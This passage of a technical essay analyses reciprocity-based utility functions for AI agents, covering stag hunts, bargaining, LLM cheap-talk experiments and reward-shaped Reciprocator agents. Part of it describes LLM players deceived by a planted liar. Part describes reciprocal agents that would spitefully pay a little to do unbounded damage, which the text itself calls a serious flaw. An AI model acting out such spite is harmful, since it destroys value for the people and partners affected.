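This p* is the tipping point, and it equals 0.7 when X = 0.2 and θ = 1. If the agent expects 80 per cent of partners to share, it gains 0.3 in fairness utility by giving up a can worth 0.2, so it shares. If it expects 60 per cent to share, it would gain only 0.1 by giving up the can, so it grabs. The same threshold applies to a single partner who the agent thinks will share with probability p.

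The tipping point is above one half at any positive stake. In an evenly mixed population, the wish to reward sharers and the wish to punish grabbers cancel out, so the value of the can makes grabbing the better choice. A higher θ moves the tipping point closer to one half but never below it.

Universal sharing has a smaller basin of attraction than universal grabbing, meaning that learning leads to it from fewer starting points. If agents watch what others do and adjust, a population moves towards universal sharing when more than 70 per cent of its members share, and towards universal grabbing when fewer do. Untrained agents that choose at random start at about 50 per cent, so they drift to grabbing. Two agents that learn only about each other are sure to end up sharing only if each starts out believing the other is more than 70 per cent likely to share. If their initial beliefs are independent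 and uniform between 0 and 1, both start above this threshold 9 per cent of the time and both start below it 49 per cent of the time. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases, the result depends on who adjusts faster.

In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where an agent loses more utility by deviating alone. It also has the larger basin of attraction. An agent that deviates from mutual sharing loses θ/2 − X, while one that deviates from mutual grabbing loses θ/2 + X, so grabbing is risk-dominant. Sharing is payoff-dominant, meaning that both agents get more utility from it. The two criteria therefore select different equilibria at every stake for which sharing is a strict equilibrium.

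Making grabbing wasteful helps less than one might expect. With damage k, a grabber who meets another grabber has less to lose by sharing, and the tipping point becomes

p* = (θ/2 + X − k)/(θ − k).

With X = 0.2 and θ = 1, damage of k = 0.1 lowers it from 0.7 to 0.67. Even as k approaches X, it falls only to 0.625. It would fall below one half only if the damage exceeded 2X, which is more than a grabber has to lose.

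Inequity-averse agents have the same difficulty. With envy weight α and guilt weight β, sharing with a sharer gains the agent (2β − 1)X, and sharing with a grabber loses it (1 + 2α)X. The tipping point is therefore

p* = (1 + 2α)/(2α + 2β).

The tipping point doesn't depend on the size of the stake, so these agents are no more cautious over a crate of soup than over a can. With a guilt weight of β = 0.75, the tipping point is 0.67 without envy and 0.8 with an envy weight of α = 0.5. It falls below one half only if β exceeds 1 + α, and an agent with that much guilt would rather throw away its extra can than keep it.

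### Adding some unconditional kindness

Giving some weight, a, to unconditional altruism, as Rabin suggests, lowers the tipping point. With θ = 1, an agent that expects a fraction p to share now gains a + (1 − a)(p − 1/2) in fairness utility by sharing. Setting this equal to X gives

p* = 1/2 + (X − a)/(1 − a).

Sharing becomes risk-dominant once a exceeds X, because p* then falls below one half. Mutual grabbing stops being an equilibrium once a exceeds (1 + 2X)/3, because p* is then negative and the agent shares even with a partner certain to grab. For X = 0.2, these thresholds are 0.2 and about 0.47.

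| Unconditional weight a (X = 0.2, θ = 1) | Tipping point | From an even mix, agents move towards | Against a known grabber, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | grabbing | grabs |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | grabbing | grabs |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | neither | grabs |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | sharing | grabs |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | sharing | grabs |
| 0.5 | none | sharing | shares |

The range between the two limits is attractive to a designer because agents there move towards sharing from an even start but still grab when paired with a known grabber. Below the range, randomly initialised agents end up grabbing, and above it, a partner that always grabs gets both cans every time. With a = 0.3, two learners with random initial beliefs both start above the tipping point 41 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent at a = 0. Mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium, so a population that starts with very few sharers still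 ends up grabbing.

A designer usually has to choose the value of a before knowing the stakes. An agent with a = 0.4 is in the right range at X = 0.2, but it shares with known grabbers at any stake below 0.1, and grabbing is risk-dominant again at stakes above 0.4. An agent with a set to one third grabs from a known grabber at every positive stake, and sharing is risk-dominant at any stake below one third.

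The lower limit also solves a problem with Rabin's original agent, which takes both cans from a partner that cannot grab. Such a partner has zero kindness, the same as the average in an evenly mixed population, so the same condition applies. Once a exceeds X, the agent leaves the second can for its partner.

### What learners do in stag hunts

Most research on this problem uses the stag hunt, a game in which two players can hunt a stag together or each settle for a smaller but safer reward. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) defines a broad class of such games. In these games, hunting together must be best, hunting alone must be worst, and a player who plays safe must do at least as well when the other hunts as when the other also plays safe. If sharing takes the place of hunting, the utility table for reciprocal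 agents in the grabbing game meets these conditions whenever X is below θ/2.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, which adjusts an agent's policy to raise its reward. Each agent received 2 if both hunted and 1 if it played safe, and the experiments varied the payoff from hunting alone. No agent receives this payoff in either equilibrium, but it determines how likely a partner must be to hunt before hunting is the better choice. When this payoff was low enough, selfish pairs usually learned to play safe. Agents did better if they were prosocial, meaning that they weighed the partner's reward equally with their own. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, because a selfish agent learns to hunt once its partner hunts reliably.

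This effect was less reliable in larger groups. In a star network of five agents, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. A single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a game where the lowest effort among the five players determined everyone's return, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

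How much one prosocial agent helped also depended on the environment. In a grid game where ripe plants rewarded both players, one prosocial agent that waited for plants to ripen could teach its partner to wait. One prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chased the nearest agent. That agent usually met the stag alone during early exploration and learned to avoid it.

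These results support unconditional kindness more directly than reciprocity, and they depend on raw rewards that already favour cooperation. In the plain grabbing game, an agent that weighs both players' cans equally gets the same score for every outcome and has no reason to learn to share, so a designer would have to add the kindness term first.

### Noise, exploration and attitudes to risk

Small, persistent mistakes also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose ten reciprocal agents revise their choices one at a time, usually choosing the best reply but occasionally making a mistake. With a tipping point of 0.7, three uncorrected mistakes bring a group of sharers down to the tipping point, but it takes seven to bring a group of grabbers up to it. If mistakes are rare, the group therefore spends nearly all its time grabbing in the long run. Evolutionary game theorists call an outcome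 stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time does not shrink to zero as the error rate approaches zero. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) notes a similar danger for simple reinforcement learners, which can end up at the risk-dominant outcome of a stag hunt even though all of them would prefer the other.

The standard result assumes agents maximise expected utility. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) replaces the expected payoff with (1/b) log E[exp(b × payoff)], where E is the average over possible partners. Agents are risk-seeking when b is positive, giving extra weight to good outcomes, and risk-averse when b is negative, giving extra weight to bad ones. The paper proves that the payoff-dominant equilibrium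 is stochastically stable if agents are risk-seeking enough, while enough risk aversion favours the action with the better worst case.

Under their formula, the tipping point in the grabbing game with X = 0.2 and θ = 1 moves from 0.7 to about 0.42 at b = 1 and to about 0.89 at b = −1. Risk-seeking could therefore replace unconditional kindness as a way to encourage sharing. The drawback is that a risk-seeking agent would also discount bad outcomes in its other decisions.

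*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found the same pattern in a stag hunt played over many steps. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt together and earned a team return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse earned about 20. Adding noise to a partner's behaviour reduced the hunters' returns sharply but the cautious agents' returns only a little. A designer who pushes agents towards the better equilibrium should therefore expect them to depend more on their partners' reliability.

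Exploration also creates noise. If every agent picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time, then even agents that have all learned to share will share only 1 − ε/2 of the time. Sharing can survive only if 1 − ε/2 is at least the tipping point p*. This means ε can be as high as 0.6 at X = 0.2, but only 0.2 at X = 0.4, where p* is 0.9. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses exploration for Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. When exploration is rare, cooperation and defection can both be stable, and the initial estimates determine which one the agents reach, but when it is frequent, only defection is stable.

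Another approach is to change how agents learn rather than their rewards. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary policy gradient with a method that adds a correction for how an agent's current behaviour will affect what its partner learns. Pairs of agents played a stag hunt, starting from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of initial policies. Ordinary learners reached the cooperative outcome from 27.0 per cent of these points, and partner-aware learners from 42.6 per cent, which is still less than half. The correction can be switched off once the agents enter the cooperative basin, where ordinary learning is enough to bring them to cooperation.

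### Talking first

Language models can also change each other's expectations by talking. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Madmoun and Lahlou had four different models play a stag hunt. Without communication, the models never all cooperated. When each could broadcast a single word before playing, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. These messages were cheap talk, meaning that they did not directly affect payoffs or commit the models to any action.

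Past experience could instead make agents expect defection. Madmoun and Lahlou also gave models written lessons from short games in which defection is the rational choice, before a longer game in which they could gain by cooperating. These models earned 27.4 per cent less than an untrained group that had received no lessons, and many of them explained that betrayal was inevitable. Models given neutral advice after the same sequence of games earned more than the untrained group, so the pessimism came from the content of the lessons.

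El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested how easily this trust breaks down. In their four-player game, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, while one who hunts stag gets 10 if all four do so and nothing otherwise. If the others choose independently, a player should hunt stag only if it thinks each of them is at least 67 per cent likely to do so. The researchers made one player announce "stag" and then always hunt hare, so the group could never succeed. The share of the other players choosing stag fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second.

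Expectations also mattered when nobody was lying. When El Mir and colleagues told models that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four cooperated in just 5 per cent of rounds. When the researchers imposed the same restriction without mentioning it, all four cooperated in every round. The researchers suggest that the warning made models treat the players whose messages they could not see as a risk. But the version without the warning also left out the number of players, so the warning may not account for the whole difference.

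It is less clear that talk would work as well in the grabbing game. In El Mir and colleagues' game, hare hunters get 3 whatever the others do, so they gain nothing by lying. A shopper who plans to grab gains if the other shares, so even a dishonest shopper has a reason to say "I will share". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied a stag hunt that has this incentive to mislead. Across that game and three others, one-sentence messages reduced how often four small open models switched actions, from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent of rounds, and mutual cooperation increased. But the tipping point in that stag hunt is only one third, so cooperation was already the risk-dominant choice. The grabbing game combines an incentive to lie with a tipping point above one half.

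A cooperative agent that can argue its case may raise cooperation more than one that only announces its choice. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed one model trained in cooperative persuasion on a team with four unmodified models. The team voted on its moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When the trained model could state its vote but not give reasons, cooperation was 38 per cent.

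### Reciprocity that outlasts the training preferences

The methods so far either keep social preferences in the agent's objective or directly change its learning and expectations. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead used social preferences only during training. At the start of each training episode, the program randomly set how much of each agent's reward came from the others' results. Each agent received a noisy reading of these weights and was told how noisy its reading was. As a result, an agent often could not tell whether its partner had a reason to help it, and had to find out from the partner's behaviour.

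Baker tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector got 4 while the other player lost 2. Training episodes continued with probability 0.9 after each round. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game when the continuation probability is at least 0.5, so a cooperative equilibrium was available, but selfish agents still learned to defect all the time.

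Agents trained with random preferences did much better. For the test, Baker removed the shared rewards and the uncertainty, so that each agent's reward was only its own payoff. The agents still cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. So they had learned to respond to their partners, which purely altruistic agents would not do.

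Reciprocity never emerged when training partners shared rewards equally and knew it. More uncertainty about how rewards were shared made it emerge faster. Baker also found it crucial that agents had unequal information and played some games against earlier versions of their partners. In a three-player version, agents learned to judge a partner they had only watched playing with others, though they were far from perfect at tracking reputations. In a harder survival game, agents took millions of episodes to form alliances, which remained less effective than those of agents trained in fixed teams.

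*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that a learning rule that aims at fairness and efficiency affects both which outcomes are equilibria and how likely players are to reach each one. Baker's random preferences seem to work this way. They lead agents to a cooperative strategy that selfish learners could have used but failed to find.

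Such a strategy differs from Rabin's reciprocity, which is part of what the agent values. Baker's agents respond to what a partner did in earlier rounds, so their training gives them no particular reason to share in a single meeting with a stranger. Baker also tested the trained policies without further training on selfish rewards. Such training might leave cooperation in place in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be an equilibrium for selfish players. But sharing is not an equilibrium for selfish players in the plain grabbing game, so an agent that kept learning from its own payoffs there would have a reason to unlearn it.

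## What does the same utility function do in bargaining?

Bargainers have more options than the two shoppers, who can only grab or hold back. One side can ask for any share of a joint gain, and the other can refuse, often leaving both with nothing. A reciprocal agent returns unkindness as well as kindness, so it will turn down some deals that would give it something, and partners who expect this ask for less.

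### A ceiling on the seller's price

Rabin works out the effect for a monopolist. A good costs the seller c to make and is worth v to the buyer, so a sale creates a surplus of s = v − c. The seller names a price while the buyer sets the most they will pay, and the sale goes through if the price is within that limit. A payoff-maximising buyer loses nothing by setting the limit at v, which lets the seller charge v and keep the whole surplus.

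Now suppose both sides expect a sale that gives the seller an amount m of the surplus. The seller could have sold at cost, which would have given the buyer s instead of s − m. The equitable payoff is halfway between these, so the buyer gets m/2 too little. The seller could also have priced the buyer out and left them with nothing, so the range is s, and the seller's kindness is −m/(2s). Buying has zero kindness, because the only alternative is wasteful, and gives the buyer a utility of s − m − θm/(2s). Refusing has a kindness of −1, which cancels the fairness term and gives a utility of 0. The buyer therefore accepts as long as the seller's share satisfies

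m/s ≤ 2s/(θ + 2s).

With the reciprocity weight θ at 1, as in Rabin's paper, the ceiling is 2s/(1 + 2s).

| Surplus s (θ = 1) | Largest share the seller can take | Amount left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20/21 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 200/201 | 0.50 |

The restraint fades because kindness, unlike money, has fixed bounds. The seller's kindness here is never below −1/2, so hurting the seller is worth at most θ/2 to the buyer, who will accept any deal that leaves them more than that. Reciprocity therefore protects a fixed amount of money for the buyer rather than a share of the surplus. A purchasing agent whose weight θ works well for small orders would give up nearly all of the surplus on a large one.

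The highest price the buyer will accept also rises with the seller's costs. If the buyer values the good at 2, a seller with costs of 0.5 can charge up to 1.63, and one with costs of 1 can charge up to 1.67. Rabin assumes that the buyer knows the costs. If the buyer has to rely on what the seller reports, the seller has a reason to exaggerate them.

Reciprocity can also lead both sides to concede something. In Rabin's labour example, a firm decides how much of its revenue R to pay a worker, and the worker simultaneously decides whether to make an effort. If both are self-interested, the firm pays nothing and the worker makes no effort. A reciprocal firm that expects effort pays out a fraction 1/(1 + 4R) of the revenue. If R is 0.25, the worker gets half, and will make the effort if it lowers their utility by no more than about 0.21. If R is 1, the firm pays only a fifth. The worker considers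 that unkind, so the exchange breaks down.

The price ceiling does not guarantee that the two sides will trade. If the seller asks for v and the buyer will pay no more than c, neither can profit by giving way alone, and each sees the other as hostile. This deadlock is an equilibrium whatever the size of the stakes.

### Offers and replies

The deadlock depends on both sides choosing at once. In most bargaining, one side sees the other's offer before replying, and Rabin's equilibrium handles such sequences badly. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) show this in *A theory of sequential reciprocity* with a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 sees player 1's move first. If the stakes are low enough, Rabin's model has an equilibrium in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 would cooperate whatever player 1 did. Player 1 never defects, so player 2 never has to act on the plan to cooperate after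 a defection, but a player who cares about reciprocity would not carry out that plan.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore let players revise their view of each other after every move. The players treat the move as deliberate and reassess its kindness, but keep their beliefs about what will happen later. In a sequential reciprocity equilibrium, players make the best choice at every point where they could move, including points that play never reaches, and their initial beliefs are correct. Utility is again the material payoff plus the sensitivity Y times the product of the two players' kindness values, which are measured in units of payoff.

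*Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007) applies this model to a small ultimatum game. A proposer can offer to split €10 evenly or to keep €7 and give €3. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A payoff-maximising responder would accept €3, so a payoff-maximising proposer would keep €7.

The unkindness of the €3 offer depends on how the proposer expected the responder to react. If the proposer expected the responder to accept anything, the choice was between giving €5 and €3, and the kindness of the lower offer is 3 − 4 = −1. If the proposer expected the responder to reject the lower offer, the choice was between giving €5 and nothing, and the kindness is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. Rejecting costs the proposer €7, so the kindness of rejecting is −7. Accepting has zero kindness, since rejection is wasteful and does not lower the equitable payoff.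 The responder therefore compares 3 from accepting with 7Y from rejecting in the first case, or 17.5Y in the second.

Accepting every offer can be part of an equilibrium if the responder's Y is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. Rejecting the lower offer can be part of one if Y is at least 6/35, or about 0.17. Between these values the responder may do either, depending on what both players expect. An offer is more insulting if the proposer expected the responder to reject it, so the responder is more inclined to do so.

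A proposer who expects the responder to reject €3 can earn €5 by offering an even split. But suppose the proposer is reciprocal too, and both players expect a low offer and a rejection. The proposer then believes the responder intends to destroy the proposer's €7 share. The low offer gives the proposer a utility of 17.5Y, and the even offer gives 5 − 17.5Y. If the proposer's Y is above 1/7, or about 0.14, the proposer prefers the low offer despite expecting its rejection, and both players earn nothing.

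This is a problem for a designer who wants to give every agent the same sensitivity. A responder needs a Y of at least 6/35 to reject the low offer, but a proposer can already join in a hostile breakdown at 1/7. Giving the two roles different sensitivities would solve the problem in this game. If the responder's Y is between 3/7 and 2/3 and the proposer's is below 1/7, the only equilibrium is an even split that the responder accepts. If the responder's Y is above 2/3, the responder can also reject the even offer and accept the low one in equilibrium, because an even offer that everyone expects to be rejected counts as unkind.

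Both kindness terms grow with the payoffs, so all these thresholds fall to a tenth of their size when the players divide €100 instead of €10. A responder with a Y of 0.5 is inside the safe range for €10 but far above it for €100. Higher stakes therefore make responders more willing to reject an unequal offer, whereas in Rabin's monopoly they make buyers less willing to refuse.

Dhaene and Bouckaert also had 172 Belgian students play the game once and state their beliefs. Just under half of the proposers offered an even split. Responders rejected only 4 of the 44 low offers, or 9 per cent, but proposers had on average expected them to reject 34 per cent. At the actual rejection rate, a low offer earned €6.36 on average and an even offer €5. At the proposers' average beliefs, a low offer was worth €4.62 and an even offer €4.65. So proposers' fear of rejection held them back more than the actual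 rejection rate justified. But fear does not explain every even split, because 19 of the 88 proposers offered one even though, given their own stated beliefs, the low offer was better both for their earnings and for reciprocity. Dhaene and Bouckaert suggest that some people also care about a fair outcome in itself.

### Computing the equilibria

For larger games, a designer would want software to find the equilibria. PRISM-games is a program that checks mathematically how systems of several agents can behave. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) extends it to games in which utility depends on beliefs. In the paper's ultimatum game, the proposer either splits 10 evenly or keeps 9. When neither player cares about reciprocity, the program finds a greedy offer that the responder accepts. When both have a reciprocity weight of 1, it finds a fair offer that the responder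 accepts. With the same weights, it also finds an accepted fair offer in a second game, where the responder can answer a greedy offer by swapping the two shares.

The program treats the two moves as simultaneous, so the responder never updates its beliefs after seeing the offer. It also selects the equilibrium with the highest total utility and doesn't show the worse ones. With the published ultimatum game payoffs and a weight of 1, a greedy offer that the responder rejects is also an equilibrium. Neither player gets any money, yet each has a utility of 11.25, which is more than the whole pie. Revenge can never produce such a gain under Rabin's formula, but this formula adds the product of the two players' negative kindness values, which is positive, to utility. The program selects the fair deal because it gives each player a utility of 14, but agents trained on this formula would still get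 a high reward when one makes a greedy offer and the other rejects it.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. The program checks every combination of actions that the players might use with positive probability and solves an optimisation problem for each. Two players with two options each have 9 such combinations, but with ten options each they have more than a million.

### When retaliation deters and when it only wastes

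Rejecting an offer in an ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing, which makes rejection a powerful threat, but many real punishments are milder. Rabin (1997), in *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency*, compares the ultimatum game with a "sabotage game". In both, a proposer can either split $20 evenly or take $18 and leave $2. In the sabotage game, the other player, the decider, cannot refuse the split but can pay 10 cents to make the proposer lose $3. A proposer who cares only about money will take the $18 even if sabotage is certain, because keeping $15 is better than getting $10 from an even split. The decider retaliates, and together they lose $3.10. Both players understand the situation, so better information would not prevent the loss.

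Retaliation deters the unfair split only if it costs the proposer more than $8. The table assumes that the decider always retaliates against the unfair split, at a cost of 10 cents, and varies how much the proposer loses.

| Damage the decider can do | Proposer's payoff from the unfair split | What the proposer does | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (no sabotage possible) | $18 | takes $18 | $0 |
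| $3 | $15 | takes $18 | $3.10 |
| $7 | $11 | takes $18 | $7.10 |
| $9 | $9 | splits evenly | $0 |
| $18 | $0 | splits evenly | $0 |

Giving the weaker side a stronger way to retaliate therefore makes outcomes worse until the threat is strong enough to deter unfair offers, and then the waste disappears. Rabin shows that for any outcome that gives the proposer more than half of the pie, some bargaining procedure makes that outcome the only equilibrium, provided that the proposer is self-interested and the decider has any taste for retaliation. For example, the proposer can end up with $12 and the decider with $1, with $7 lost. This only requires an unfair offer that leaves the decider slightly more than $1, and a way to retaliate that costs the decider a few cents and the proposer about $7.

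The waste is also small when the proposer cannot demand much. If the rules guarantee the decider at least $9, the proposer gains only $1 by being unfair, so a punishment of more than $1 deters it. Rabin concludes that unequal bargaining power partly causes inefficiency, and that laws giving labour unions more bargaining power may reduce strikes and inefficient work rules. In markets where AI agents trade, a minimum offer or a right to walk away may therefore matter as much as the agents' own preferences.

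### Fighting over where to meet

Reciprocal agents can also end up in conflict when neither has an advantage over the other. In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing. If they go to the same event, the person who prefers it gets 2X and the other gets X. If they go to different events, both get nothing. Two programs are in the same position if they need a common file format but each does better with its own.

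Payoff-maximisers in this game can settle on either event. But suppose two reciprocal players each expect the other to insist on their own favourite. Each then sees the other give up X just to deny them 2X, which has a kindness of −1. With θ = 1, insisting yields a utility of 0, because being as unkind as possible in return cancels the fairness term, while giving in yields X − 1. So hostile miscoordination is an equilibrium in Rabin's model when X is below 1. When X is below 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which each player spitefully goes to the event the other prefers.

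Chicken has a more costly failure. If both players dare, each loses 2X. If only one dares, that player gets 2X and the other gets nothing, and if both back down, each gets X. When both expect to dare, each has a kindness of −1, so daring is worth −2X and backing down is worth −1. Mutual daring is therefore an equilibrium when X is at most 1/2. Applying Rabin's definitions to the other outcomes gives the full pattern:

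| Stake (θ = 1) | Equilibria in which players do not randomise |
|---|---|
| X below 1/4 | both dare; both back down |
| X between 1/4 and 1/2 | both dare; both back down; one dares and the other backs down |
| X above 1/2 | one dares and the other backs down |

The same weight, θ, makes both the most even outcome and the most destructive one possible. Payoff-maximisers with no way of deciding who should back down dare a third of the time in equilibrium, so they crash in one meeting out of nine. Reciprocal agents in the hostile equilibrium crash every time. Their material loss is limited because mutual daring stops being an equilibrium once each player's loss from it exceeds θ. But a designer who raises θ to protect cooperation at higher stakes also raises this limit, so agents will fight at higher stakes too.

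Reciprocity can also fail to sustain sharing that would leave both players better off. In Rabin's partnership game, player 1 can dissolve a business, which gives each partner 5X, or leave the money in and trust player 2. Player 2 can then share, which gives each 6X, or take everything, which gives player 2 12X and player 1 nothing. As in Isoni and Sugden's trust game, a player 1 who expects to gain by trusting is not being kind, so player 2 has no kindness to repay. However large θ is, player 2 takes the 12X, and player 1, foreseeing this, dissolves the partnership.

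The result is more hopeful in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, which does not count dissolving as wasteful. Trusting then has a kindness of 6X − 5.5X = 0.5X, sharing has a kindness of 3X, and taking everything has a kindness of −3X. Player 2 therefore shares if 6X + 1.5YX² is at least 12X − 1.5YX², which holds when X is at least 2/Y. With Y = 1, the partners can trust each other if X is 2 or more. Whether a reciprocal agent can be a reliable business partner thus depends on a technical choice about which options count as wasteful.

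### Language models at the bargaining table

A designer can tell a language model what attitude to take in bargaining instead of writing a kindness function for it. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games over $10 with six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well behind the leading systems. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and varied how the models reasoned before acting. Some did not reason explicitly, some thought step by step, and others considered their own beliefs and aims, the other player's, or both.

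Pairs of fair agents always reached a deal, nearly always in the first round. Pairs of greedy agents still reached one in 93.7 per cent of games. Greedy proposers got 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, less than the 70 per cent or more that the researchers expected of greedy people. The researchers suspect that training models to be cooperative weakens instructions to be greedy, but they did not compare the models with versions without that training. A correction to the paper in October 2026 confirms that the models understood their roles. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, so the shortfall comes from how far they pursued that strategy.

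The results on reasoning about the other player's mind are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Such reasoning brought opening offers closer to human norms than step-by-step thinking did, but models with no explicit reasoning did almost as well. Considering both players' minds worked best for decisions about accepting offers. When the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between games, most differences between reasoning methods did not hold up, while the effects of the assigned attitudes largely did. A designer can therefore expect telling a model to be fair to have more effect than telling it to think about its partner.

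These games reveal little about whether the models would give up money to punish a partner. A rejected offer led to another round, up to five in total, so a responder who rejected an early offer was usually holding out for a better one. Only a rejection in the last round left both players with nothing. The attitudes were also fixed in advance, whereas a reciprocal agent would become generous or hostile depending on how its partner behaved.

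### Spite and the willingness to refuse

One worry about reciprocal agents is that they can become spiteful, giving up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's. Rabin's utility function has this effect because it puts a negative weight on the partner's payoff whenever the partner seems unkind. In the grabbing game, the weight on a grabber's payoff is −θ/(2X). With θ = 1 and X = 0.2, this is −2.5, so within the range of outcomes the game allows, the agent would give up as much as 2.5 units of its own payoff to destroy one unit of the grabber's.

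Rabin's bounds on kindness limit what an agent will pay for revenge to at most 1.5θ in any game, but they don't limit the damage it can do. Because the kindness function divides by the range of possible payoffs, the most harmful option has a kindness close to −1 whether it costs the victim $3 or $3 million. In the sabotage game, an agent that would pay 10 cents to do $3 of damage would also pay 10 cents to do $3 million of damage. This is a serious flaw in an agent that may be able to take destructive actions cheaply. The problem is worse under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, where the satisfaction from revenge grows with the damage.

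The case for keeping some willingness to punish is that agents without it invite exploitation. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that partly identify with each other, with each agent's utility a weighted average of both players' shares. A proposer that gives its partner any less weight than itself takes everything, and the responder accepts because it counts the proposer's gain partly as its own. The researchers then made agents treat any share below a fairness threshold as a loss. With the threshold at one half, responders accepted only half or more, however closely they identified with the proposer.

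This kind of deterrence need not reduce the responder's payoff. If a self-interested proposer in an ultimatum game knows what the responder will reject, it makes an acceptable offer and the responder never has to punish. Rabin attributes the rejections seen in experiments almost entirely to proposers who misjudge the other side. An agent that announces its minimum share, and can prove it will hold to that minimum, would remove much of the proposer's uncertainty.

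A fixed rule to refuse any share below 40 per cent would deter a greedy proposer just as well as a taste for revenge, and the agent would gain nothing from the other side's loss. In the sabotage game, where the agent has no offer to refuse, the rule would not lead it to retaliate, so no money would be wasted. But refusing still costs the agent money when it has to act, so the rule deters only if the agent cannot override it. The designer also has to decide in advance what a fair share is, which is easy when the two sides are splitting $20 and much harder when they value different things.

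## Has reciprocity built into reinforcement-learning agents produced cooperation?

Several research groups have built some form of reciprocity into learning agents, and most report more cooperation, sometimes from partners that care only about their own rewards. All their experiments use games in which cooperation raises the players' total payoff. The results are therefore good evidence about prisoner's dilemmas and the wasteful grabbing game, but only indirect evidence about the plain grabbing game, where the total is two cans whatever the players do.

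Reciprocity can be built into an agent as a preference, a strategy or a training aid. As a preference, it raises the agent's own reward when the agent treats others as they have treated it, as in Rabin's utility function. Of the three, only a preference gives an agent a reason to share with a stranger it will never meet again. As a strategy, reciprocity is a rule about when to cooperate and when to retaliate, whatever the agent's reward measures. As a training aid, it only shapes what the agent learns, so a designer can remove it afterwards.

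### Rewarding an agent for repaying influence

The trained agent closest to Rabin's formula is the Reciprocator, which Zhou, Hong and Kao designed for games with several rounds (*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, 2024). Its reward multiplies what the partner has done for the agent by what the agent now does for the partner, much as Rabin multiplies the partner's kindness by the agent's own.

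To measure this, the program estimates each agent's expected return, Q, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect given the current state and everyone's latest actions. It then asks how much of that return is due to one agent's choice. The value influence (VI) of agent i on agent j is

VI(i on j) = Q for j after i's actual action − average Q for j over i's usual actions.

The Reciprocator keeps a running balance, B, of the influence it owes its partner:

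new B = old B + VI(partner on Reciprocator) − VI(Reciprocator on partner).

The subtraction lets the Reciprocator settle its account. Without it, a single good or bad turn could justify rewarding or punishing the partner forever. At each step the Reciprocator also receives an added reward of

old B × VI(Reciprocator on partner).

The Reciprocator gains by helping a partner that has helped it (a positive balance) and by harming one that has harmed it (a negative balance). The program multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the reward from the game.

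In the grabbing game, a partner that shares always leaves the Reciprocator with X more than a partner that grabs. If the partner usually shares half the time, then, ignoring later rounds, sharing has a value influence of +X/2 and grabbing −X/2, the same numbers as in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. With a weight of w and a balance of X/2, the Reciprocator gains wX²/2 in added reward by sharing and gives up a can worth X. It therefore shares if X is at least 2/w, so the stake has to be large enough, as in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model but unlike in Rabin's.

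Rabin compares an action with the midpoint of what was possible, while the Reciprocator compares it with what the partner usually does. If the partner shares 90 per cent of the time, each act of sharing counts for +0.1X and each grab for −0.9X, and if the partner always shares, sharing counts for zero.

### What the Reciprocators achieved

Zhou and colleagues first tested the Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets about −1 if both keep cooperating and about −2 if both keep defecting. The table shows each agent's average reward. The "meta-learner" is an agent that has practised steering an opponent's learning over many complete training runs.

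| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | Self-interested | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | Meta-learner | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| Self-interested | Meta-learner | −1.88 | −0.65 |

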